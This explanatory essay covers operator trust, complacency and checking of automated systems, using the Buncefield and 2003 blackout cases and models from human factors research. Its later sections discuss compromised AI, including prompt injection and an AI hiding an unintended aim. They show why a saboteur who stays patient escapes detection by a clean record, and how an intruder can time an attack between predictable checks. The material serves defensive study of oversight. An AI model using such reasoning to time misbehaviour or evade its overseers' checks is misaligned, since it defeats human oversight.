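# How Human Operators Trust, Check and Doubt AI Systems That May Be Compromised

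## Operators, automation and what "compromised" means

An operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can intervene in it, for example in a power station, refinery, cockpit or hospital. Nearly everything an operator knows about the process comes from readings, meaning anything the system shows about the state of the world, such as a gauge, a status light, an alarm or an AI's written summary. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have spent decades studying readings that are wrong because something broke. There is less research on readings that are wrong because a person or a piece of software is working against the operator.

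At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. An automatic gauge displayed the level on a screen in the control room. At 03:05 on Sunday the displayed level stopped moving while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same measurement, so none of them could sound. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, control room staff habitually relied on the alarms, so nothing prompted the supervisor to check the screen. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm, but it was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed a white vapour cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed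 the fire alarm button at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost at once. The explosion killed nobody, but it injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days.

For two and a half hours the control room had a false-normal reading, one that shows normal conditions while the true state is abnormal.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means the computer measures the process, compares the measurement with a target and moves the valves or rudders. In a text hosted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming,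 monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Monitoring takes up nearly all of a quiet shift.

No one can watch a whole plant or power grid at once, so alarms first pick out what needs attention. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 power failure in the northeastern United States and Ontario, distinguishes status alarms from limit alarms. A status alarm shows the state of a device, such as a circuit breaker that is open when it should be closed. A limit alarm goes off when a measured quantity, such as the voltage on a line, passes a preset limit. Decision aids also give advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) repeats a list of four kinds: advice on a problem's underlying cause, its relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out.

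Operators who rely on alarms to flag problems take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and they are usually right. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled at 14:14, and no further alarms reached the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off. The pens on several control room charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid value, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, the operator dismissed the news as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. The company's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, believed that everything on it was running again, and did not check with the control room. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC,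 the North American grid reliability council, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system, although scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time on a typical day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described this trap twenty years earlier. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to automate them away. The designer's own errors then cause operating problems, and the operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the operator may have little support. The remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

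Automation makes it harder for operators to take over a process. Their manual skills fade without use, and they lack a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators responding to an alarm don't have that time, so they must act on minimal information when the process is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual.

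Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, writes that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. She concludes that an alarm system must watch for rare abnormalities, and asks who will notice when the alarm system fails. She does not expect the operator to notice, because people stop watching a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts closely fit her description.

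Bainbridge's argument about monitoring bears most directly on compromised systems. A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor standard for deciding which outputs to accept. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. She ends with the irony that the automated systems that need intervention least often may need the largest investment in operator training.

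*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument built on other people's studies and a few observations from plants, and some of its claims are stronger than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which little happens, and Bainbridge grants that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice. Her evidence on the burden of checking is thin. It comes from a study by Ephrath, which she knew from a 1980 talk, in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her point about judging a superior decision-maker rests on logic, but it is weaker wherever the operator can test an output without doing the full calculation, for example by checking that the level is rising in a tank that is receiving petrol.

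Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's argument to their own profession. They interpret an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem it is meant to solve bigger, and use the idea to examine training, procedures and design, the remedies that human factors engineers usually prescribe.

### Honest faults and compromised systems

Bainbridge wrote about equipment that breaks. This is an honest fault, a failure that nobody intended and that does not adapt to the operator. In a compromised system, someone or something working against the operator's purpose shapes the outputs without the operator's knowledge. Compromise differs from an honest fault in intent, timing and concealment.

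The backup switch at Buncefield needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have mistaken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the switch was useless by accident. In a compromised system, the wrong reading serves an end opposed to the operator's. That end may be a person's, but software that steers its outputs towards a goal its operators did not choose also fits the definition.

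A saboteur can choose when a device fails. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in a little over three months, almost always without harm. A saboteur would have needed it to stick only once, on a night when the tank was filling and the backup was out of order. Engineers install backups because independent failures rarely coincide. If a gauge and its backup switch each fail on one night in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one night in 10,000. That figure no longer describes the risk when someone can make the failures coincide by choosing the moment or disabling both devices.

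Nobody is trying to hide the traces of an honest fault, either. A level reading that stays constant while a pipeline is pumping is a clue, and later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm on this mismatch. Someone who falsifies a reading has reason to remove such clues, and to change approach when operators learn what to look for. The Stuxnet malware hid damage to Iranian centrifuges behind normal readings, whereas nobody intended the valve light at Three Mile Island to mislead operators. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Designers can try to make honest faults obvious, but they cannot require an adversary to do the same with an attack.

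Operators may be unable to tell an accidental fault from a deliberate compromise. A stuck gauge and a falsified one can show the same number. Accidental faults can also be hard to detect because, as Bainbridge points out, automatic control may counteract a developing failure so steadily that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The difference still affects how useful a check is. A second screen that draws on the same software may expose a broken monitor, but it doesn't help against an intruder in that software. The operator then needs an independent check, meaning evidence that would still hold if the suspect system's output were false. Tanker drivers provided one at Buncefield when they saw the vapour, though too late, and a neighbouring utility provided another when it phoned FirstEnergy.

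An AI system can become compromised by several routes, and they differ in what would put it right.

- An intruder may gain access to the running system or to the data that feed it. At Buncefield the regulators found the gauging system's security set so that all control room staff could change any parameter, alarm settings included, though nothing indicates that this played a part in the accident. Shutting the intruder out and restoring clean software may be enough.
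- Someone may tamper with the training data or with the finished model before the AI reaches the control room. A backup copy of that model then carries the same defect.
- An AI that reads logs, messages or manuals may meet hostile text in them and treat it as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model and the software around it can both be unaltered, and the trouble may disappear along with the document.
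- The AI may pursue an aim of its own that training produced without anyone wanting it. There is no outsider to find in that case, and the system that conceals the aim may be the one that writes the operator's summaries.

### Hits, misses and the base rate

Whether an operator suspects a system or accepts it, the decision can be right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering, has a name for each of the four outcomes.

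| | Operator suspects the system | Operator accepts the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is compromised | Hit | Miss |
| System is not compromised | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The same table also applies to the simpler question of whether a reading is false, whatever the cause. FirstEnergy's operators had a miss of this kind that lasted more than 90 minutes.

How likely a suspicion is to be correct depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the system is compromised. If the base rate is *b*, and the operator suspects a share *h* of compromised cases and a share *f* of uncompromised cases, then the share of suspicions that are correct is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

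In a hypothetical 10,000 shifts, the system is compromised in 10, and the operator suspects it in 9 of those. The operator also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the other shifts, which makes about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 suspicions are correct. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, about 15 in 100 are correct. Each false alarm takes time and may cause a needless shutdown.

The base rate of accidental faults can be estimated by counting them. The Buncefield gauge stuck about once a week that autumn, often enough to make any motionless reading worth checking, but the defects log did not show the count and the Operations Manager did not know it. The base rate of compromise can seldom be estimated this way, because few cases are known, others may have stayed hidden, and adversaries can change how often they attack.

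### Control rooms in 2026

Automation continues to move operators away from the process. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), expect operators of advanced reactors to supervise through digital displays and take few manual actions in routine running. For decades, operators have also learned about the plant from vibration and sound, which gave them a check independent of the displays. In the new designs, some of which put several reactors under one distant control centre, they will depend entirely on what the displays show.

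AI is entering this setting as an adviser. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes an assistant, built on the kind of language model used in chatbots, that could give reactor engineers and operators insights in real time. The rules are less advanced, and a review of the NRC's regulatory guides, summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, lists training and human factors engineering among the areas with gaps concerning AI. The American Nuclear Society's article *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* covers an international project whose report recommends setting up a group to develop technical guidance. One idea from that project is to check the AI's output against rule-based software or a physics model. This could work well against a faulty AI, but it would work against falsified sensor data only if the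 physics model took its measurements from a different source.

Morrow and Hughes Green warn that operators can err by trusting automation too much as well as too little. They mention cyber disruption once, as something communication links must withstand. They do not discuss a display that works perfectly but shows false values.

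## Trust, reliance and calibration

Operators cannot verify every reading, so they act on many without checking. How often they do this depends partly on trust, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as the attitude that a system will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability here means that the person has something to lose if the system fails. This definition is now the usual one in the field.

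Reliance is the act of following a system or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is how far the system would in fact serve the operator's goals. The engineers Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain of causes, which they borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow.

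An operator's trust, their reliance and the system's trustworthiness do not always match. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their reliance matched their trust, but neither was justified. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, called disuse, when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

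Reliance can also differ from trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. People will rely on automation they know is faulty if they learned about the fault beforehand. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who had less knowledge of their own to use instead.

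### Lee and See's framework

Calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts a system and how far it deserves trust. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to a system's objective capabilities and its actual performance. When equipment fails only by accident, an operator who watches for long enough can judge its capability from its performance. But a sabotaged system can perform perfectly for months and still be capable of wrecking the plant.

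Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator rates their trust at 70 out of 100 for a detector that is right 60% of the time, and at 75 for one that is right 99% of the time. That operator's trust has poor resolution, because it barely changes despite the large difference in capability.

Specificity has a functional and a temporal form. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a pump's controller while doubting the display that shows its flow. High temporal specificity means trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An operator with perfect temporal specificity would stop trusting a display the instant an intruder took it over, but nobody can do that unless something observable changes at that instant.

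Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator might trust a tank gauge because it has shown correct levels for six months, because they understand how a float and a sensor produce the number, or because the manufacturer says the gauge suits petrol tanks. People infer one basis from another, so a run of good performance can persuade an operator that the process is sound and the purpose benign.

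Trust tends to be steadier when it has several bases. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on understanding a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based on reliable behaviour alone. They are wary of applying this to machines. Between people, purpose includes whether the other person has a motive to lie, but the automation they had in mind has no motives, so its purpose can only be what its designers intended. An intruder may replace that purpose with their own while the manual stays the same.

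### The pasteurisation experiments

Bonnie Muir, a doctoral researcher in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, studied trust using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Muir and Moray published two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation at the University of Tsukuba in Japan for a replication, reported in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In Lee's version, a pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk goes round again. The operator adjusts the heater by hand, but can set the pump's flow or leave it to an automatic controller.

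The experiment varied the quality of the pump and of its display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% too much every time, or a flow with random error. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high every time, or a figure with random error. Each operator ran all nine combinations of pump and display four times, rating the pump after each run. Twelve male students took part after at least eight training sessions each. Three let the main vat run out of control and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis.

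When both pump and display were accurate, mean trust in the pump was 83.8 out of 100. When the pump was accurate but the display read 10% high, it was 82.5, and the students' trust in the display was also almost unchanged. They processed about 96% of the milk successfully in both cases, so the false reading did not hurt their performance. Random error in the display did reduce trust. Averaged over all three kinds of pump, ratings were 83.0 with the accurate display and 74.9 with the erratic one. The study had only nine students, but the older experiments found a similar pattern. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, apparently because people can learn to work around a constant error. An intruder who wanted to keep an operator's trust would therefore do better to falsify readings consistently than erratically.

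Muir and Moray also studied whether distrust spreads. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review on air traffic management for the European agency EUROCONTROL, reports that a faulty pump display lowered operators' trust in the same pump's working controller, but not in similar, independent systems. Limiting distrust in this way makes sense for accidental faults, since one broken pump is little evidence that the next is broken, but it makes less sense for an intrusion, because an intruder who has falsified one display may have reached the others.

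John Lee (1992) continued the work under Moray at the University of Illinois. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports four experiments on a pasteurisation plant. In the first, transient and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials. Trust fell after a transient fault and then recovered. During a continuous fault, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it.

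Lee and See describe these changes with a first-order differential equation. Its solution after a sudden change is

*T*(*t*) = *F* + (*S* − *F*)*e*^(−*t*/τ)

where *S* is trust at the start, *F* is the level it is heading for and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly it gets there. To take invented numbers, suppose a fault sends trust from 80 towards 50 with a time constant of three trials. After three trials it has covered 63% of the distance and stands at about 61. Most of the movement comes early, with a long tail.

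Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully return to its old level even after the automation improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control had little chance to learn of the improvement because they could no longer watch the automation working. Later experiments found fuller recovery. Lewandowsky and colleagues, using another simulated plant, found that trust dropped abruptly after faults and recovered when the automation ran without them. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the research, drivers of a simulated automated car lost trust only briefly after a rare request to take over.

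The EUROCONTROL review draws a stronger conclusion from John Lee's model: operators start a session with a certain level of trust, and only their latest one or two experiences change it. If so, a system that misbehaves once and then behaves well could regain much of the lost trust within a few trials. Over longer periods, the order of good and bad performance also matters. Lee and See report that trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved, which would favour a saboteur who behaves well first.

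### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In Muir's questionnaire, people marked a 100-millimetre line to show, for example, how much they trusted the pump. The best-known general questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as that the system is reliable. The other five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that the person is suspicious of its intent. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and average all 12, so an operator who finds a system reliable but doubts its intent can get the same score as one who gives every statement a middling rating.

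A trust score does not measure suspicion, which is a separate state of active inquiry. Even the trust ratings of pilots under simulated attack need to be read alongside what the pilots did. The word "trust" may not suit every workplace. The EUROCONTROL review found some evidence that air traffic controllers think about whether their equipment works, not whether they trust it. EUROCONTROL's companion volume, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems: Measures* (2003), nonetheless offers a trust index for controllers' computer tools.

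The alternative is to infer trust from behaviour, such as how long an operator leaves a controller on automatic, or how often the operator overrides or checks it. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, collected both kinds of data from 130 people. Each did 100 ten-second trials, steering a drifting circle with a joystick while an automated detector reported whether drone photographs contained a threat. The detector was right in only 62 to 70% of trials. People could accept its report or switch to the photographs to check, which took half a second each way and interrupted the steering. They rated their trust after every trial.

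People fell into three groups when sorted only by their trust ratings. Some adjusted their trust roughly as probability theory recommends, some had trust that swung widely, and some, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, had very little trust throughout. The disbelievers were also the least likely to follow the detector without looking, so ratings matched behaviour in this experiment.

The two studies agree less well on how closely trust is related to use. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use of the automation. In the Japanese replication the correlation was only 0.31, so trust ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Mean trust ranged from 73 to 85 across the nine versions of the plant, but the share of time on automatic stayed between 60 and 68%. One reason is that three of the nine students always ran the pump by hand and another three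 always left it on automatic. John Lee's model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, but it combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's personal bias, and followed them over time, so his result does not show that trust alone predicts use.

Other measures have also given conflicting results. Lee and See cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then ignored the automated aids more often. They also cite a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency. In one experiment with automation of constant reliability, the people rated as more prone to complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while the rest caught 18.7%. Screening control room operators with such a questionnaire might reject the people who are better at catching failures.

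### Why a good record cannot rule out sabotage

In nearly all these experiments, trust responded to performance. Performance is a sensible guide to a machine that breaks by accident, but it is less reliable for a compromised system, because an adversary can let the system perform well for as long as that is useful.

1. Operators learn how far to trust a system mainly from its past performance.
2. Past performance is a guide to future performance only if the same causes go on operating.
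3. A patient saboteur lets the system behave well until a chosen moment, so before that moment its record looks at least as good as an honest system's.
4. Evidence that is at least as likely under sabotage as under honesty cannot make sabotage less likely.
5. Therefore a good record, however long, cannot show the operator that the system is free of patient sabotage.

The fourth step is a theorem of probability. To see it in numbers, suppose that an honest system succeeds in 99.9% of uses, independently each time, and that a sabotaged one always succeeds until its moment comes. Before seeing any record, the operator puts the chance of sabotage at 1%. If *s* is that starting probability and *r* is the honest system's success rate, the probability of sabotage after *n* flawless uses is

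*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*^*n*)

An honest system has a chance of 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. Multiplying by the 99% starting chance of honesty gives 0.364. A sabotaged system is certain to get through, so its 1% starting chance stays at 0.01. After 1,000 successes, the probability of sabotage has therefore risen from 1% to 0.01 / (0.364 + 0.01), or about 2.7%.

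The rise comes entirely from assuming that sabotaged systems are more dependable than honest ones, so it does not mean that operators should fear machines for being reliable. In practice, a sabotaged pump will have ordinary faults too. The next table compares the first saboteur with one whose system has the same accidental faults as an honest system, and with an impatient saboteur who has a 1% chance of striking at each use.

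| Flawless uses so far | Saboteur's system never fails by accident | Saboteur's system has ordinary faults | Saboteur is impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.0% | under 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 60% | 1.0% | under 0.001% |

The 60% should not be taken literally, because it requires the operator to know that every honest system fails, on average, once in a thousand uses. If half of honest systems succeeded 99.99% of the time, the probability of a saboteur after 1,000 uses would be about 1.6% instead of 2.7%. Whatever the assumptions, the probability of a saboteur who is certain to wait never drops below 1%. The last column shows how much the argument depends on the saboteur's patience, since a clean record is good evidence only against a saboteur who would probably have struck already.

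The first step, a claim about people, is only partly true, since operators also hear about a system from manuals, trainers and colleagues. But experience does change their trust. In the Japanese replication, trust in pumps that responded exactly rose from 77.5 in the first run to 81.7 in the fourth. This small rise came even though the average includes displays that were wrong. Muir and Moray found, as did John Lee, that people who trust a system also look at it less, so the later part of a long record may contain fewer real observations than the early part.

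The operator's record of how a system has performed may also be wrong. Chung and Yang told their participants after every trial whether there had really been a threat. Control room operators seldom get this feedback, and often learn how a system performed from the system's own readings. If nobody discovers that a normal reading was false, operators will remember it as another success. FirstEnergy's alarm system went silent when it failed, so a count of its false alarms would have shown no errors.

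### Honest faults, process and purpose

The first of two serious objections to this argument is that most failures are accidental, and records are very informative about those. A count of the times the Buncefield gauge had stuck would have been such a record. An operator who ignored records because a saboteur might be waiting to act would lose that information and end up rejecting good equipment.

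The objection is right about ordinary faults. Operators can use a system's record to estimate how often it will fail if it is not compromised, but they need to judge separately whether it is compromised. How much that judgement matters depends on the damage sabotage could do. Suppose the chance that the system is compromised is 2.7%, as in the example, and that a saboteur would then certainly cause one failure in the next 1,000 uses. The operator should expect about 0.97 ordinary failures and 0.027 deliberate ones. Sabotage is the larger risk only if a deliberate failure would do more than about 36 times the damage of an ordinary one. That might be far-fetched for a milk pump, but it is plausible for a refinery safety system, because a saboteur can choose when it fails.

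The other objection is that performance is only one of Lee and See's three bases of trust, and operators can also trust a system because they understand its process and purpose. This objection is stronger, because that understanding provides evidence that a saboteur cannot supply merely by waiting. Suppose that engineers inspect the system in the example after its 1,000 uses, with a method that catches 90% of sabotaged systems and passes every unsabotaged one. If the system passes, the probability of sabotage falls from 2.7% to about 0.3%, which no number of flawless uses could have achieved.

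The source of the evidence about process and purpose therefore matters. A description of purpose is easy to write, and Muir and Moray's operators had a high level of faith in the automation early on, when such a description was most of what they had to go by. Reputation can also mislead. In a study that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate cancelled this effect.

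Evidence about process can fail in the same way when the system provides it. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that security analysts have traditionally studied software that took no part in the analysis. AI agents now summarise evidence, write tests and explain their own actions, and their explanations can be fluent without reflecting what produced the output. An operator who reads such an explanation may believe they are basing their trust on the system's process when they are relying on another of its outputs. The inspection in the example lowers the probability of sabotage only because the engineers' result doesn't depend on the saboteur's cooperation.

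## Complacency, or checking too little

Operators look less often at systems they trust, as Muir and Moray's students did with their pump. This frees time for other work, and with dependable equipment it is often the right choice. It becomes complacency when an operator checks an automated system less often than its risk warrants. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE (Gawron, 2019), quotes an older definition from the US aviation incident reporting system, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a behaviour and a judgement that the operator's assumption was unjustified. Researchers can observe the behaviour, but to make the judgement they need a standard for how much checking would have been justified.

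### Fatigue, boredom and vigilance

A complacent operator may be wide awake but miss a falling pressure because they are busy with something else. This differs from fatigue, which can cause the same miss by slowing the operator's reactions, and which rest will help.

Boredom is more closely related to complacency, and the same people tend to be prone to both. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates filled in questionnaires on both. The scores correlated at about 0.6, so each accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Students with high complacency scores were also worse at catching an automated system's failures. Lee and See cite the opposite result, so the complacency questionnaire is a poor guide to who will check.

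Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, interest in it comes partly from surveillance problems of the Second World War that persist today. Vigilance declines over a watch even in someone who has nothing else to do and never looks away. Complacency concerns where people direct their attention, and occurs only when something else competes for it. One way to separate the two is to give people a monitoring task on its own and then alongside other work.

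### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports this comparison in two experiments with 40 people, who completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 of those people.

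Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, and moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, software watched four gauges for them. In every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position 16 times. When the software detected this, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. The green light was a false-normal reading, although the gauges just below it showed the fault.

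For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had the same average number of missed faults to find, 4.5 per block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

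The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the 11 later blocks, people with variable software caught significantly more of its failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. Detection stayed low among people with constant software. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, so participants had to deal with every fault themselves. Those used to constant software improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

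Both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the people with variable software had not gained their advantage by neglecting their other work. Parasuraman and his co-workers explained this advantage with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way.

Unexpectedly, people whose software had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it missed two faults in 16 or seven. If complacency came simply from high reliability, the less reliable software should have kept people more alert. But the study had only 24 people split into four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

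The 1993 paper also reports that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. A general decline in vigilance should have appeared there too, so competition for attention explains the misses better than fatigue or a fading ability to detect signals.

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a quiet control room. Participants had ten minutes of practice, and the software missed several faults in every block, whereas the Buncefield gauge stuck about once a week. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance with software that is 99 to 100% reliable, but the experiment did not test that.

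*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure it, and that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. It combines complacency and automation bias, the tendency to give automation too much weight, in a single model based on attention. Reports from working pilots fit the review's account of competing tasks. Gawron cites an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992, in which the main problem was failure to monitor. The most frequent cause of that failure was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation.

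Gawron also describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. This would be complacency if they hadn't noticed the failure, but not if they had noticed and kept using the aid anyway.

### How often an operator ought to check

In 2000 Neville Moray, who had supervised the pasteurisation experiments, and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". They argued, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when poor system design may be at fault. They also argued that a missed signal does not prove the operator checked too little, because a person with several displays can look at only one at a time and will miss things even if they divide their attention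 perfectly. Researchers cannot call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often that operator should have looked.

The 1992 results partly address this objection. People with variable software caught far more failures without doing worse on their other tasks, so the others could apparently have done better too. But the objection still matters outside the laboratory, where there is seldom a comparison group. Aerossurance reports that British rail accident investigators, looking back to 2005, found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers. Because the label fits so many cases, it does little to explain why any particular one happened.

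A simple calculation can supply a standard. Suppose that each check costs *k*, that the system fails at a rate of λ failures per hour, and that every hour of undetected failure costs *L*. If the operator checks every *T* hours, checking costs *k*/*T* per hour. An accidental failure may begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before the operator finds it, and failures cost λ*LT*/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

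*C* = *k*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

Frequent checks make the first part large and rare checks make the second part large. The total is lowest where its rate of change with *T*, which is −*k*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero. This gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*k*/(λ*L*))

If a check costs 1 unit, an hour of undetected failure costs 500 units and the system fails once in 1,000 hours, the best interval between checks is 2 hours, or 20 hours if the system fails once in 100,000 hours. The formula assumes that failures are rare, that each lasts until the operator checks, and that a check always finds it.

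| Time between checks | Cost per hour if the system fails once in 1,000 hours | Cost per hour if it fails once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| 20 hours | 5.05 | 0.10 |

If a system fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator who goes from checking every 2 hours to checking every 20 is complacent, because the total cost rises about fivefold. With the more reliable system, the same change cuts the total cost by about four-fifths. Checking less often can therefore be the right response to evidence that a system is reliable, and an operator who never does so wastes effort.

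*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates that, in a flight simulation like Parasuraman's, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is. Under the formula above, however, a person facing seven missed faults in ten minutes should check about 1.9 times as often as a person facing two. The two answers may differ because the formula assumes that an unnoticed fault keeps causing losses, whereas in Parasuraman's simulation it cleared itself after ten seconds. A standard of checking made for one task can therefore be wrong for another.

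The model's creators applied it to earlier experimental data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. This seriously challenges the usual reading of such experiments, because low detection rates may partly show that people are still learning how to share their attention between tasks.

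### When an adversary chooses the moment

The checking formula works for accidental faults because they begin at random and their rate does not depend on when anyone checks. An intruder who knows the schedule can start just after one check and work until the next. With checks every 2 hours, such an attack causes 1,000 units of loss, while an accidental fault causes 500 on average. With checks every 20 hours, the losses are 10,000 and 5,000.

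The failure rate is a bigger problem, because a λ based on past accidental failures leaves out attacks. An attacker may also use the checking schedule to decide whether to act. Suppose an intruder needs three undisturbed hours to overfill a tank. Checks every two hours would always interrupt the attack, but checks every 20 hours, the best interval for a very reliable gauge, would leave plenty of time for it.

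Operators can deny the intruder this certainty by checking at unpredictable times. Suppose that they make the same number of checks but pick the times at random, so that a check is equally likely at any moment, no matter how recently the last one took place. Knowing when earlier checks happened then gives the intruder no help. If the checks are *T* hours apart on average, the chance that at least one falls during an attack lasting *d* hours is

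1 − *e*^(−*d*/*T*)

The next table uses an average of one check every 2 hours. It assumes that the intruder knows the regular schedule, and that any check made while an attack is under way exposes the attack.

| Length of attack | Chance that regular checks expose it | Chance that random checks expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0% | 22% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 39% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 78% |

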